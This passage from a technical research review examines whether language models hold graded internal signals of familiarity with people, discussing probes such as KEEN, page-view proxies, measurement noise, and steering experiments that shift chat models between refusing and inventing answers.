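Another possibility is that the model knows very little about almost everyone on the list. If it recognised a third of the top decile and nobody else, the rank correlation would be 0.09, about the same as Gemma-4-12B's. Giordano and Razniewski found a similar pattern in answers from Llama 4 Scout, which recalled little at any level of popularity. However, recognising one real entity in 30 would raise the AUROC against invented names only from 0.50 to about 0.52, so most of the separation would have to come from something else.

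Brzezinka's probe could be a *detector of real-looking names*. Such a detector would give invented names low scores and all real names similar, higher scores, which is roughly the pattern in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. A classifier using only short letter sequences reached 0.786 on these names. Hidden states also contain detailed information about how common tokens are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a regression on hidden states explained roughly 92% to 94% of the variation in the current token's training frequency, in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B. The probe reads hidden states several tokens after the name, so the model would have to carry this information forward, and the study didn't test whether it does.

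The probe may also miss a signal that is there. In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka calculated the direction from the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes to the average for famous ones. On held-out names, this direction separated famous athletes from the other two groups with an AUROC of 0.80. Half of the comparison group were obscure real athletes, so even if the direction separated famous athletes from invented ones perfectly, its AUROC against the obscure ones would be 0.60. The hidden states therefore contain some information related to fame. The graded probe may have found so little of it because hand-picked celebrities are much more famous than most people in the top three deciles. Another possible reason is that the probe's opposite class contained only invented names. If popular names are easiest to separate from invented ones by whether they look real, the probe will mostly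 detect that, and its score will be a poor measure of fame. Training a regression on page views, using only real names, would show whether Gemma-4 has a graded signal that this probe misses.

### How well page views represent exposure

Familiarity scores could also seem to rise only weakly with popularity because page views are a poor measure of how much a model has read about a person. If familiarity correlates with this exposure at 0.8, exposure correlates with page views at 0.35, and familiarity and page views are related only through exposure, then familiarity correlates with page views at only about 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28.

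Some studies report a much closer relationship between popularity and exposure. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of people's names in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They sampled 5,000 people from Wikidata and kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Across these 400, mentions had a rank correlation of 0.820 with page views. The correlation was 0.003 within the least mentioned group and 0.557 within the most mentioned group.

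The high overall figure comes mainly from leaving out the middle. If page views separate the two groups perfectly, the overall correlation is 0.75 plus one eighth of the sum of the correlations within the groups:

0.75 + (0.003 + 0.557)/8 = 0.82

This matches the reported value. The other 4,600 people, who include those most likely to be partly known, are not part of the calculation.

The near-zero result for rarely mentioned people partly reflects the narrow range of their counts, and counting names is unreliable. When Gottesman and colleagues searched Wikipedia for exact names, the share of relevant passages fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. It fell to 27% when they included aliases and ignored capitalization. Mozafari and colleagues used a language model to filter out ambiguous aliases, but people with identical names can still share a count.

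*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) made a broader comparison and found a lower rank correlation, 0.351, between the page views of 35,868 entities and how often their names occurred in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. The true relationship is probably stronger, because the sample was so small that ESPN and Dell Technologies each occurred in it only once.

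*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.814 between popularity and frequency in The Pile, a large training collection. It covered only 525 concepts, from India, with 3.8 million occurrences, to the video game *Dark Souls*, with 49. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Wikidata counts seem a poorer substitute for frequency in training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared them with counts in Dolma, another training collection, and found a rank correlation of 0.255.

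Professional distinction is also an imperfect guide to whether models recognise someone, because a person can win a very competitive medal without much being written about them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.575 between the citation counts of 345 researchers and how often 140 models recognised them. Li and Shi found that only about one model in eight recognises an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist.

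Timing adds further error because Brzezinka counted page views over a recent 12-month period, after the models' training data had ended. An athlete who became famous during that year could be in the top decile despite being almost absent from the training data, while a retired player with thousands of old match reports could be several deciles lower.

### Polish page views and models trained on other languages

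Polish page views reflect the interests of Polish Wikipedia readers. A speedway rider may be very popular with them but almost absent from English or Chinese text, while a Polish musician who built a career in New York may have fewer Polish readers but much more coverage in English. Polish page views could therefore rank these people in the wrong order for Gemma-4 or Qwen3, even if the models' familiarity closely followed their training text. With a correlation of 0.8 between familiarity and exposure in the training text, but only 0.12 between that exposure and Polish page views, the expected correlation between familiarity and page views is about 0.10.

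The base-model comparison therefore has two possible explanations. Extra Polish training may have made a weak familiarity signal more graded. Alternatively, the signal may already have been graded, and the Polish text changed which people appeared most often in the model's training data, bringing it closer to the interests of Polish readers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, which makes the second explanation plausible. Counting mentions of each person in the text used for PLLuM's extra training would help distinguish them.

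Brzezinka also measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about the entity, which is a more international measure than Polish page views, and got practically the same results. This is some evidence against the idea that Gemma-4 and Qwen3 have a graded signal that Polish page views fail to show. But many of the less popular people probably have an article only in Polish, so the number of editions can't rank them against each other.

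The language of the question is a less likely explanation. Brzezinka reused the names from the first study, unchanged, but asked the question in English instead of Polish. If Gemma-4 struggled with Polish questions, the English one should have separated the groups better, but the separation was slightly weaker on average.

Probes trained on questions in one language also kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC for distinguishing famous from invented names when tested in the other language. In a stricter test, Brzezinka evaluated them on entities that had not appeared in training in either language. The Bielik probes kept 98% to 100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74% to 93%, apparently because they depended more on the particular names they were trained on.

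### Graded evidence from other models

No other study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test a recognition probe across a graded range of popularity in English, or in models with more than 14 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues came close by estimating training frequency from measures of linearity, but they didn't test whether a model recognises a person. A few other studies provide partial evidence.

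*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped the subjects of questions put to LLaMA-3-8B into three bands by monthly page views. It classed answers as correct, wrong but based on something the model associates with the subject, or wrong with no such basis. The last kind made up 94% of answers in the lowest band and 34% in the highest. The subjects' hidden states also tended to be smaller for these answers than for the other two kinds. This suggests that hidden-state size increases with popularity, but three bands are too few to tell a gradual increase from a growing share of recognised subjects.

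*SpanUQ* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to estimate how uncertain the model is about each part of a biography. In the training data, average uncertainty was 0.16 for people with more than 100,000 monthly page views and 0.48 for those with fewer than 10,000. The probe's AUROC was 0.953 for the most popular group, 0.951 for the middle group and 0.937 for the least popular. A probe trained on individual statements can therefore work almost equally well at different levels of popularity. However, it estimates uncertainty about what the model has written, not familiarity with a name.

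Familiarity might also be measured by the probability a model assigns to an entity's name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) calculated the average log-probability of the tokens in each name for 22 models. The rank correlation between this value and page views averaged 0.70 across the models, higher than any value in Brzezinka's table, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. It was stronger in larger models and those trained on broader web text. However, a name can also be probable because its parts are common, so this measure mixes familiarity with the entity and familiarity with the string.

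The best evidence of gradation in a larger model comes from its answers rather than its hidden states. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly asked OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters which of two people was more popular, and turned the choices into a ranking. Among the 200 people mentioned most in the training data, the ranking's correlation with number of mentions was 0.533 for the smaller model and 0.602 for the larger one. The models probably recognise nearly all of these people, so a binary signal for recognised or unrecognised would not produce such a correlation. But the models could be judging popularity from facts they recall, such as a world title, without any separate familiarity signal. Among the 200 people mentioned least, the correlations were only 0.146 and 0.137.

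## How well familiarity scores predict the number of facts recalled

Popularity is only an indirect guide to what a model can recall about a person. A more direct test is whether a score computed from the person's name predicts how many questions about them the model answers correctly. Gottesman and Geva ran this test by training a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities) to predict that number instead of separating known names from unknown ones.

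### How KEEN works

Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 subjects from PopQA and used templates to write an average of 5.3 questions about each, such as "Who is the father of" followed by the name. They then calculated the share of each subject's questions that each model answered correctly. Their grading was generous, because an answer only had to be right under one of several wordings and less specific answers could pass. For example, "France" could count as Napoleon's birthplace.

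They then gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name. They saved the hidden state at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up the model. In a 32-layer model, these would be layers 23, 24 and 25.

Next, they rescaled every number in these hidden states so that its lowest value across the subjects became 0 and its highest became 1. Suppose that one of the numbers ranges from −4 to 4 and is −2 for the goalkeeper. It becomes 0.25. If the numbers in the same position in the other two layers become 0.40 and 0.55, the average of the three is 0.40. The averages for all positions form a vector z, and the probe turns this vector into a score between 0 and 1:

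KEEN score = σ(θ·z)

θ is a list of weights, learned by minimising the average squared difference between the score and the share of correct answers. If KEEN gives the goalkeeper a score of 0.55 and the model answers two of six questions correctly, the squared error is (0.55 − 0.33)², or about 0.05. The researchers also tried a version without the sigmoid function, but its scores stayed in a narrow range around 0.5.

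The probe was fitted on 2,223 subjects, tuned on another 555, and tested on the remaining 694. The table shows correlations with the share of correct answers. It includes a similar probe that reads the output of the last attention step instead of the hidden states.

| Model | KEEN | Last attention output | Page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
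| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

If scores and fact counts followed normal distributions, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that the subject with the higher fact count also has the higher KEEN score in about 72% of random pairs. For page views, which have a correlation of 0.28, the figure would be 59%.

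These models date from 2019 to 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. Later studies mostly use internal signals to predict whether a single answer will be correct.

### Biographies, and a fairer test for page views

Gottesman and Geva also used KEEN to predict the accuracy of biographies that the models wrote. They took the accuracy figures from FActScore, a method that splits a biography into separate claims and calculates the share that the person's Wikipedia page supports. Probes trained on these figures reached correlations of 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. Accuracy differs from the number of facts recalled, because a model could get a perfect score by making only three safe claims about a person.

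The evidence from biographies is also more limited. The test covered only about 40 people, judging by the p-value that Gottesman and Geva report for Vicuna 13B. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.44 to 0.81.

KEEN's advantage over page views is smaller than it looks in the table. A few subjects have far more page views than the rest, and they heavily influence any correlation with the raw numbers. When the researchers used a logarithmic scale instead, the correlation between page views and the accuracy of Vicuna's biographies rose from 0.37 to 0.65, about the same as KEEN's. KEEN stayed ahead on the questions, though probably by less than the raw figures show.

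Probes trained on questions also worked on biographies, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.62. The two datasets shared only one subject, so the probes must have learned something more general than a list of names.

This transfer helps with another problem, which is that most of KEEN's question subjects weren't people. Only 1,092 of the 3,472 had a question about occupation, while 1,979 had one about genre, so many were films or songs. KEEN could partly be detecting what kind of thing a name refers to. When Gottesman and Geva converted the hidden states into vocabulary items, the items that raised the score included "Players", "Senator" and "Movie". In Pythia 12B, subjects for which "Players" scored highly included football clubs such as AC Milan and Aston Villa, and the model answered 60% to 75% of the questions about them correctly, compared with an average of 35%.

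KEEN's correlation of 0.64 means that it explains 41% of the total variation in fact counts. If the type of subject accounts for 15% of the total variation and KEEN detects the type perfectly, KEEN would explain 26 of the remaining 85 percentage points. Its correlation among subjects of the same type would then be √(0.26/0.85), or about 0.55. The biographies are all about people, so their results can't come from telling people apart from films, though they could come partly from telling politicians apart from athletes.

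### Noise in a count of five questions

Even a perfect measure of knowledge couldn't correlate perfectly with a fact count from five or six questions, because luck affects the count. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. The example below estimates the count's reliability from assumed values.

Suppose that a model's true accuracy, meaning the share of all possible questions about a person that it would answer correctly, has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The true variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. With *n* questions per person, chance adds an average variance of

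(0.30 − 0.30² − 0.0625) / *n* = 0.1475 / 5.3 ≈ 0.028

The reliability is therefore 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.028), or about 0.69. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a perfect measure of true accuracy would reach only 0.83. An observed correlation of 0.65 would correspond to a true one of

0.65 / √0.69 ≈ 0.78

With 20 questions per person, reliability would rise to 0.89, and the unchanged probe would show a correlation of about 0.74.

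The published results provide a rough check of these assumptions. A prediction with correlation *r* has an average squared error of at least V(1 − *r*²), where V is the variance of the measured fact counts. The errors reported for Pythia 12B imply that V is at most about 0.075, compared with 0.090 in the example. Pythia 12B answered 35% of the questions correctly on average, so the reliability of its fact counts would be at most 0.53 and the true correlation at least about 0.88. For Vicuna 13B, the same calculation gives a reliability of at most 0.61 and a true correlation of at least 0.77.

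These corrected figures could be too high, because the calculation treats each person's questions as random draws from everything one could ask. Chance would affect the scores less if everyone were asked the same mixture of easy and hard questions. If a researcher always asked the six questions about the goalkeeper from the earlier example, the variance due to chance would be about a third of what the formula gives.

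Even if the true correlation were 0.78, the typical error for each person would be 0.25 × √(1 − 0.78²) ≈ 0.16, or about one question in six. KEEN could therefore distinguish the goalkeeper from LeBron James much more easily than from another second-division player.

KEEN scores also vary less than the fact counts, so they tend to be too high for subjects on which the model's accuracy is low and too low for those on which it is high. Any prediction fitted by least squares behaves this way. With a correlation of 0.64, a well-fitted score should rise by only about 0.41 points (0.64²) for each point of measured accuracy. The narrower range therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe is too simple, though Gottesman and Geva suggest that a more complex one may be needed.

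### Guessable answers and the choice of questions

Even after the correction for noise, accuracy on a particular set of questions isn't a measure of knowledge. A model could guess the answers to many of KEEN's questions, including 922 about citizenship and 632 about the languages a person speaks. The name of one subject, Jaroslav Kocián, suggests a Czech who speaks Czech. If citizenship and language were two of six questions about him, a model that had never seen his name would get a third of them right, close to Pythia 12B's average for all subjects.

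Guessing is a problem mainly because some names reveal more than others, so it raises some people's fact counts more than others'. The hidden state for a name probably contains information about nationality, which a probe can use to predict which subjects will have guessable answers. The resulting correlation would be real, but it would partly measure how much can be guessed from the name.

The available questions also differ between people, so two people could have different fact counts because one set of questions was harder. Wikidata may list a father, mother and spouse for a medieval king, but only a club, position and birthplace for a goalkeeper. For place of death, the paper lists the question "In what [obj_type] was [subj] born?" Unless this is only a misprint in the list of templates, a correct birthplace would be marked wrong for anyone who died elsewhere.

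*Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge separately for each fact, as a combination of subject, relation and object, partly because this makes it easier to control for guessable answers. The choice of relation also affects how often models invent answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on 15 relations and 3,000 made-up subjects, which the models couldn't have known anything about. It found that models invented answers more often for relations they compute more linearly, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.83 across models.

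The form of the name matters too. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared questions that used an entity's standard name with ones that used an alternative. Pythia 12B was more accurate for entities that appeared often in the training text and for name forms that appeared often, although the entity's frequency usually mattered more. The goalkeeper's fact count could therefore change if a researcher used a nickname instead of the full name.

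### When the score and the fact count come apart

If KEEN measures knowledge, teaching a model about someone should raise that person's score. Gottesman and Geva tested this by training LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, separately for each subject, while keeping the probe unchanged. On average, accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18.

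The extra training also made the model worse at answering questions about other subjects, but those subjects' KEEN scores barely changed. Among 85 of these subjects examined in one of the retrained models, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

They suspected that the information was still in the middle layers but that later layers no longer used it. To test this, they copied the name's hidden states from the middle of the retrained model into its second-to-last layer, skipping most of the layers in between. Average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original value. This probably overstates the recovery somewhat, because a question counted as correct if copying from any one of four layers gave the right answer. The recovery is still large enough to suggest that KEEN reflects what the hidden state contains, which can be more than appears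 in the model's answers.

KEEN scores were also lower for subjects about which Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B more often gave answers such as "I'm not sure". Part of this relationship follows from how the probe is trained, because it learns to predict accuracy and an answer without the correct fact counts as wrong.

### Training on fact counts or on famous and invented names

KEEN's training data includes subjects about whom the model answers a third or half of the questions correctly, so a score of 0.55 is an estimate that the model will answer 55% of the questions about a subject correctly. The same score from a probe trained on famous and invented names is not an estimate of that percentage.

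As a simplified case, suppose a model's hidden state contains two signals, one for whether a name belongs to a real person and one for how many facts the model has about that person.

| Person | Real-person signal | Facts signal | Two-class score | Fact-count score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real player, no facts known | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goalkeeper | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
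| LeBron James | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a two-class dataset, both signals are 0 for invented players and 1 for famous ones. A probe trained on this dataset with a penalty on large weights gives the signals equal weight, so its score before the sigmoid is proportional to their average. The training data for a probe of fact counts includes people for whom the signals differ, so that probe learns to ignore the first signal. The two probes' results match for the invented player and LeBron James but differ for everyone in between.

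Real hidden states are much messier. A direct comparison would require training both kinds of probe on the same model and scoring the same people. The first study found near-perfect recognition but poor descriptions in small models, which Brzezinka takes as a sign that models learn to recognise entities long before they learn rarer facts about them.

### Correct descriptions across the popularity range

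In the second study, Brzezinka tested whether a probe trained on popular and invented names could predict whether a model would describe an entity correctly. The test used 240 real entities, 24 from each popularity decile. The largest model in each of the four families wrote five one-sentence descriptions of each entity, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each description was factually correct. A second judge, GPT-5.2, checked 960 of the 4,800 descriptions and agreed on 89.8%. Agreement was more modest after correcting for chance (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), because two judges who mark most descriptions wrong will often agree anyway.

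Bielik-11B correctly described 6% of the entities in the least popular decile and 68% in the most popular. In the most popular decile, PLLuM-12B described 43% correctly and Qwen3-14B 16%. Gemma-4-12B often declined to answer, and the judge usually marked these refusals as correct. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from zero in the least popular decile to 25% in the most popular.

The next table compares the same probe on two tasks. An entity counts as correctly described if most of the five answers were correct. The last column shows how well disagreement among the five answers predicted mistakes.

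| Model | Entities correctly described | Probe, real vs invented | Probe, right vs wrong (95% interval) | Disagreement, right vs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | about 51 | 0.934 | 0.764 (0.70–0.83) | 0.805 |
| PLLuM-12B | 25 | 0.903 | 0.722 (0.62–0.81) | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 0.859 | 0.914 (0.80–0.99) | 0.806 |
| Gemma-4-12B | not comparable | 0.871 | 0.409 (0.34–0.48) | 0.761 |

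The number for Bielik-11B is derived from its published error rate. For both this model and PLLuM-12B, the probe is clearly better at separating real from invented names than right from wrong descriptions. Gemma-4's score below 0.5 is misleading because the refusals marked as correct were mostly about unfamiliar people. Of the 149 entities it described, it was mostly correct about only 13, which Brzezinka considers too few to estimate an AUROC.

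Qwen3-14B's high AUROC is based on seven entities. If one of them had received the lowest familiarity score, the AUROC would have dropped by up to 0.14. Still, the result suggests that the few entities this model has learned about have high familiarity scores, which would fit the idea that its popularity curve is flat because it has learned about almost nobody on the list.

Popularity could cause both high familiarity scores and correct answers, so Brzezinka tested whether familiarity scores improve predictions of mistakes based on page views and domain. They did for Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001), although the Qwen3-14B result again depends on very few correct answers. This is evidence that familiarity scores add some information, but the p-values don't measure how much. Page views are an imperfect measure of exposure, so the scores may help simply because they reflect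 the model's training text more closely.

Brzezinka reports that the probe also beats page views at choosing which questions Bielik-11B should answer. However, the reported scores are 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views on a measure where lower is better, so they favour page views unless the two numbers were swapped.

This test doesn't measure how many facts the model recalls either. A one-sentence description can be correct whether the model knows a lot about the goalkeeper or mentions only the profession. A single invented detail can also make it wrong, as often happened with the famous athletes in the first study.

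### One score for every question

KEEN gives the goalkeeper the same score whether the question is about profession or birthplace. In Gottesman and Geva's example, the probe might predict that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it can't identify which facts the model lacks, such as the military academy he attended.

Under the accuracies assumed in the noise calculation, a single score per person can explain at most about 30% of the variation in whether answers are right. If a model answers 30% of all questions correctly, the variance of individual answers, counting each as 0 or 1, is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Differences in true accuracy between people account for 0.0625 of that. The other 70% of the variance is between questions about the same person.

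If true accuracies followed a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions, this perfect score would still separate right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. All of that separation would come from comparing answers about different people. Right and wrong answers about the goalkeeper would get the same score, so the AUROC for the goalkeeper alone would be exactly 0.5.

A researcher could improve on this without finding any signal for a particular fact. Some relations are easier for almost everyone, so the chance of a correct answer could be estimated as

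p = σ(familiarity + easiness of the relation)

If the goalkeeper has a familiarity of 0, and easiness is 2 for professions and −1.5 for birthplaces, the estimated chance of recall would be 88% for the goalkeeper's profession and 18% for the birthplace. For a star with a familiarity of 3, the estimates would be 99% and 82%. This formula would still fail for someone whose birthplace is famous and whose career is obscure, so a signal for individual facts should have to outperform it.

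*Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) estimates whether a language model knows a given fact without using the model's hidden states at prediction time. A separate embedding model turns the text of the fact into a vector, and a linear function of that vector gives the estimate. This method can presumably learn that models know people's professions more often than their birthplaces, but it has less direct access to what a particular model has stored about a particular person.

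### Signals for a single question

A probe that reads the hidden state after the whole question has access to both the person and the fact requested. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested such probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the hidden state h at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer, and calculated the average for questions it went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. The probe's direction w is the first average minus the second. With m as the midpoint between the two averages, the score is

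score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

They learned the direction from general trivia questions and applied it to other datasets, including one with questions about the birth years of about 16,000 notable people. For comparison, they trained a classifier whose only input was an embedding of the question's text.

| Model | Trivia, hidden states | Trivia, question text | Birth years, hidden states | Birth years, question text |
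|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.722 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.723 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.709 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.760 | 0.673 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.623 |

On trivia, the text alone predicted better than the hidden states in five of the six models, so much of what makes a trivia question hard can be detected from its text. On birth years, the hidden states predicted better in every model, by 6 to 13 percentage points. The direction learned from trivia therefore contains some information about the model's own knowledge that carries over to questions about people. It failed on a set of mathematical word problems, where it scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

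The dataset has only one question per person, so a score that measured only familiarity with the person could achieve the same AUROCs. The results therefore don't show that the probe can distinguish a fact the model has from one it lacks about the same person. Asking several questions about each person and comparing the right and wrong answers within each person would test whether it can.

Some of the highest-scoring mistakes were near misses, such as Mistral 7B's answer of 1892 for the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The reference answers also contain errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who died in 1935.

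Ferrando and colleagues also used hidden states from just before the answer begins to find a feature that separates correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. They scored each feature by the difference between its average activation before correct answers and before wrong ones, divided by the standard error of that difference. Unlike the score they used to find known-entity features, this score takes the strength of the activation into account.

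The AUROC is in the same range as those for trivia and birth years, although it comes from a single feature instead of a weighted sum of thousands of numbers. On ordinary web text, the feature is active in passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. It may therefore represent uncertainty in general, including uncertainty that the text describes. Ferrando and colleagues asked about several attributes of each entity, so their dataset could be used to compare answers about the same entity, but the AUROC pools answers across entities.

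Signals that appear after the model has answered may be more useful for rare people. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used 12 models and four datasets, including PopQA, to train probes that detect wrong answers from the hidden states at the answer. To find the source of the probes' information, they blocked later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

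Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular entities and correct answers, while answer-anchored cases more often involved rare entities. When the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, the probe's output for answer-anchored cases hardly changed. In these cases, the probe apparently used information in the answer itself about whether it was likely to be true.

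Part of the link with popularity could come from how Luo and colleagues define the groups. If blocking the question makes the probe label nearly every answer wrong, the label would change almost only for answers first labeled right, and those are more often about popular entities. Repeating the comparison among answers with the same initial label would show how much of the difference remains.

If the difference is real, a probe applied only to the goalkeeper's name or the question would miss information that becomes available once the model has written a birthplace. Brzezinka's results are compatible with this. Disagreement among five finished answers predicted mistakes at 0.76 to 0.81 in all four models, while the familiarity probe's results varied much more. However, the difference between the best and second-best methods was not statistically significant for any model.

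## What models say about people they partly know

A chat model asked where a second-division goalkeeper was born can name a town, give a broader answer such as the country, or decline to answer. Its response can depend both on its familiarity with the name and on the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant.

### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic chat model from October 2024, answers questions about some people but declines to answer questions about others. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given text. For each question, they mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others in producing the answer. Because the map describes the replacement, they tested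 it by changing the same features in the original model.

Haiku doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When it continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When asked in chat format which sport he plays, it apologised and declined to name one.

In the chat version, "can't answer" features were active. These features get input from others that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names also promoted declining. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

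Raising the "known" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Lowering them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". However, raising the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The researchers had to push features far beyond their natural activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

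This circuit could explain how a model invents facts about people it partly knows. If a familiar name is enough to suppress the default, the model answers whether or not it knows the fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as a misfire that can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

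### A wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is an example of a person partly known to Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one of his papers, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Haiku had evidently learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, since it chose a famous paper from that field. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

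| Person | Question | "Known" features | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Sport | Active | Correct |
| Andrej Karpathy | A paper | Several active, but more weakly | Wrong |
| Josh Batson | A paper | Inactive | Declined |

A graded familiarity signal would produce this pattern, but three people are very little evidence. The researchers identified the "known" features in the question about Jordan, so some of them may respond less to scientists than to athletes, or less to questions about papers than to questions about sports. Asking which field Karpathy works in would help separate familiarity with the person from confidence about the particular fact. Batson's zeros are also hard to interpret, because training favours inactivity in such features and could hide a faint signal, as it can in sparse autoencoders.

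The case is better evidence that weak recognition can be enough for a model to answer. When the researchers substantially lowered Karpathy's "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. When they raised the "known" features for Batson, Haiku invented an answer, and larger increases had stronger effects.

### Steering models towards and away from refusal

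Ferrando and colleagues had already used steering to change refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities and added the direction of their unknown-entity feature at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. The model then declined almost every question about players, films, cities and songs.

Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Changing the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals much more. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

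The features came from a base model without chat training, so chat training seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal. Steering with the unknown-entity direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name. Those layers use this attention to retrieve facts, so the steering may have hindered recall as well as encouraging refusal.

These experiments reveal little about the middle of the range. The dataset left out entities with exactly one correct answer, and the main tests used a single strong push, about twice the length of the hidden state.

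Brzezinka varied the strength of the push in Gemma-4-12B. The direction d was the one already described, which runs from obscure and invented athletes to famous ones, scaled here to length 1. At layer 30, Brzezinka changed each hidden state h to

h + α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d

where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, 3,840 is how many numbers it contains, and α is the dose. Since √3840 is about 62, a dose of 8 adds a vector 13% as long as the hidden state, and a dose of −24 adds one 39% as long. This is gentler at each token than the earlier experiment, but Brzezinka applied it at every token, including those of the answer as the model wrote it.

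There were 13 doses and 42 athletes in each group.

| Athletes | Declined without steering | Declined at +8 (more familiar) | Declined at −24 (less familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure real | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

For the obscure and invented athletes together, the refusal rate fell from 73% to 0%. The model instead wrote fluent biographies, including some of people who don't exist. When Brzezinka had the model write five answers per athlete with some randomness, the results at both ends were nearly the same.

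As a control, Brzezinka steered with three random directions of the same strength. They never caused a refusal, but they often garbled the text. At the doses where the familiarity direction made the model decline to answer about everyone, all of the outputs from random directions were garbled, so they couldn't contain a recognisable refusal. The mildest doses are more informative, because some outputs remained readable and still contained no refusals. A better control would be a direction with some other meaning, such as footballers minus swimmers, that changes the model's answers without garbling them.

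Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it. This probably matters little, because directions calculated from only some of the athletes were almost identical and separated the remaining athletes equally well. A bigger limitation is that the direction contrasts famous people with a mixture of obscure and invented ones, so it may reflect fame or how real a name looks as well as familiarity. The experiment also covers only athletes and one model.

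### Whether a cut-off explains the refusals

These results seem to fit the hypothesis that the model's later layers apply a cut-off to a graded signal. In the earlier example, the cut-off was 2.5, the goalkeeper's signal was 2.9 and the star's was 4.7. Lowering everyone's signal by 0.5 puts the goalkeeper below the cut-off, while the star stays above it until the reduction exceeds 2.2. As the reduction grows, the model would decline to answer about more people, starting with the least familiar. The refusal rate would therefore rise gradually, even though the model either answers about a given person or declines.

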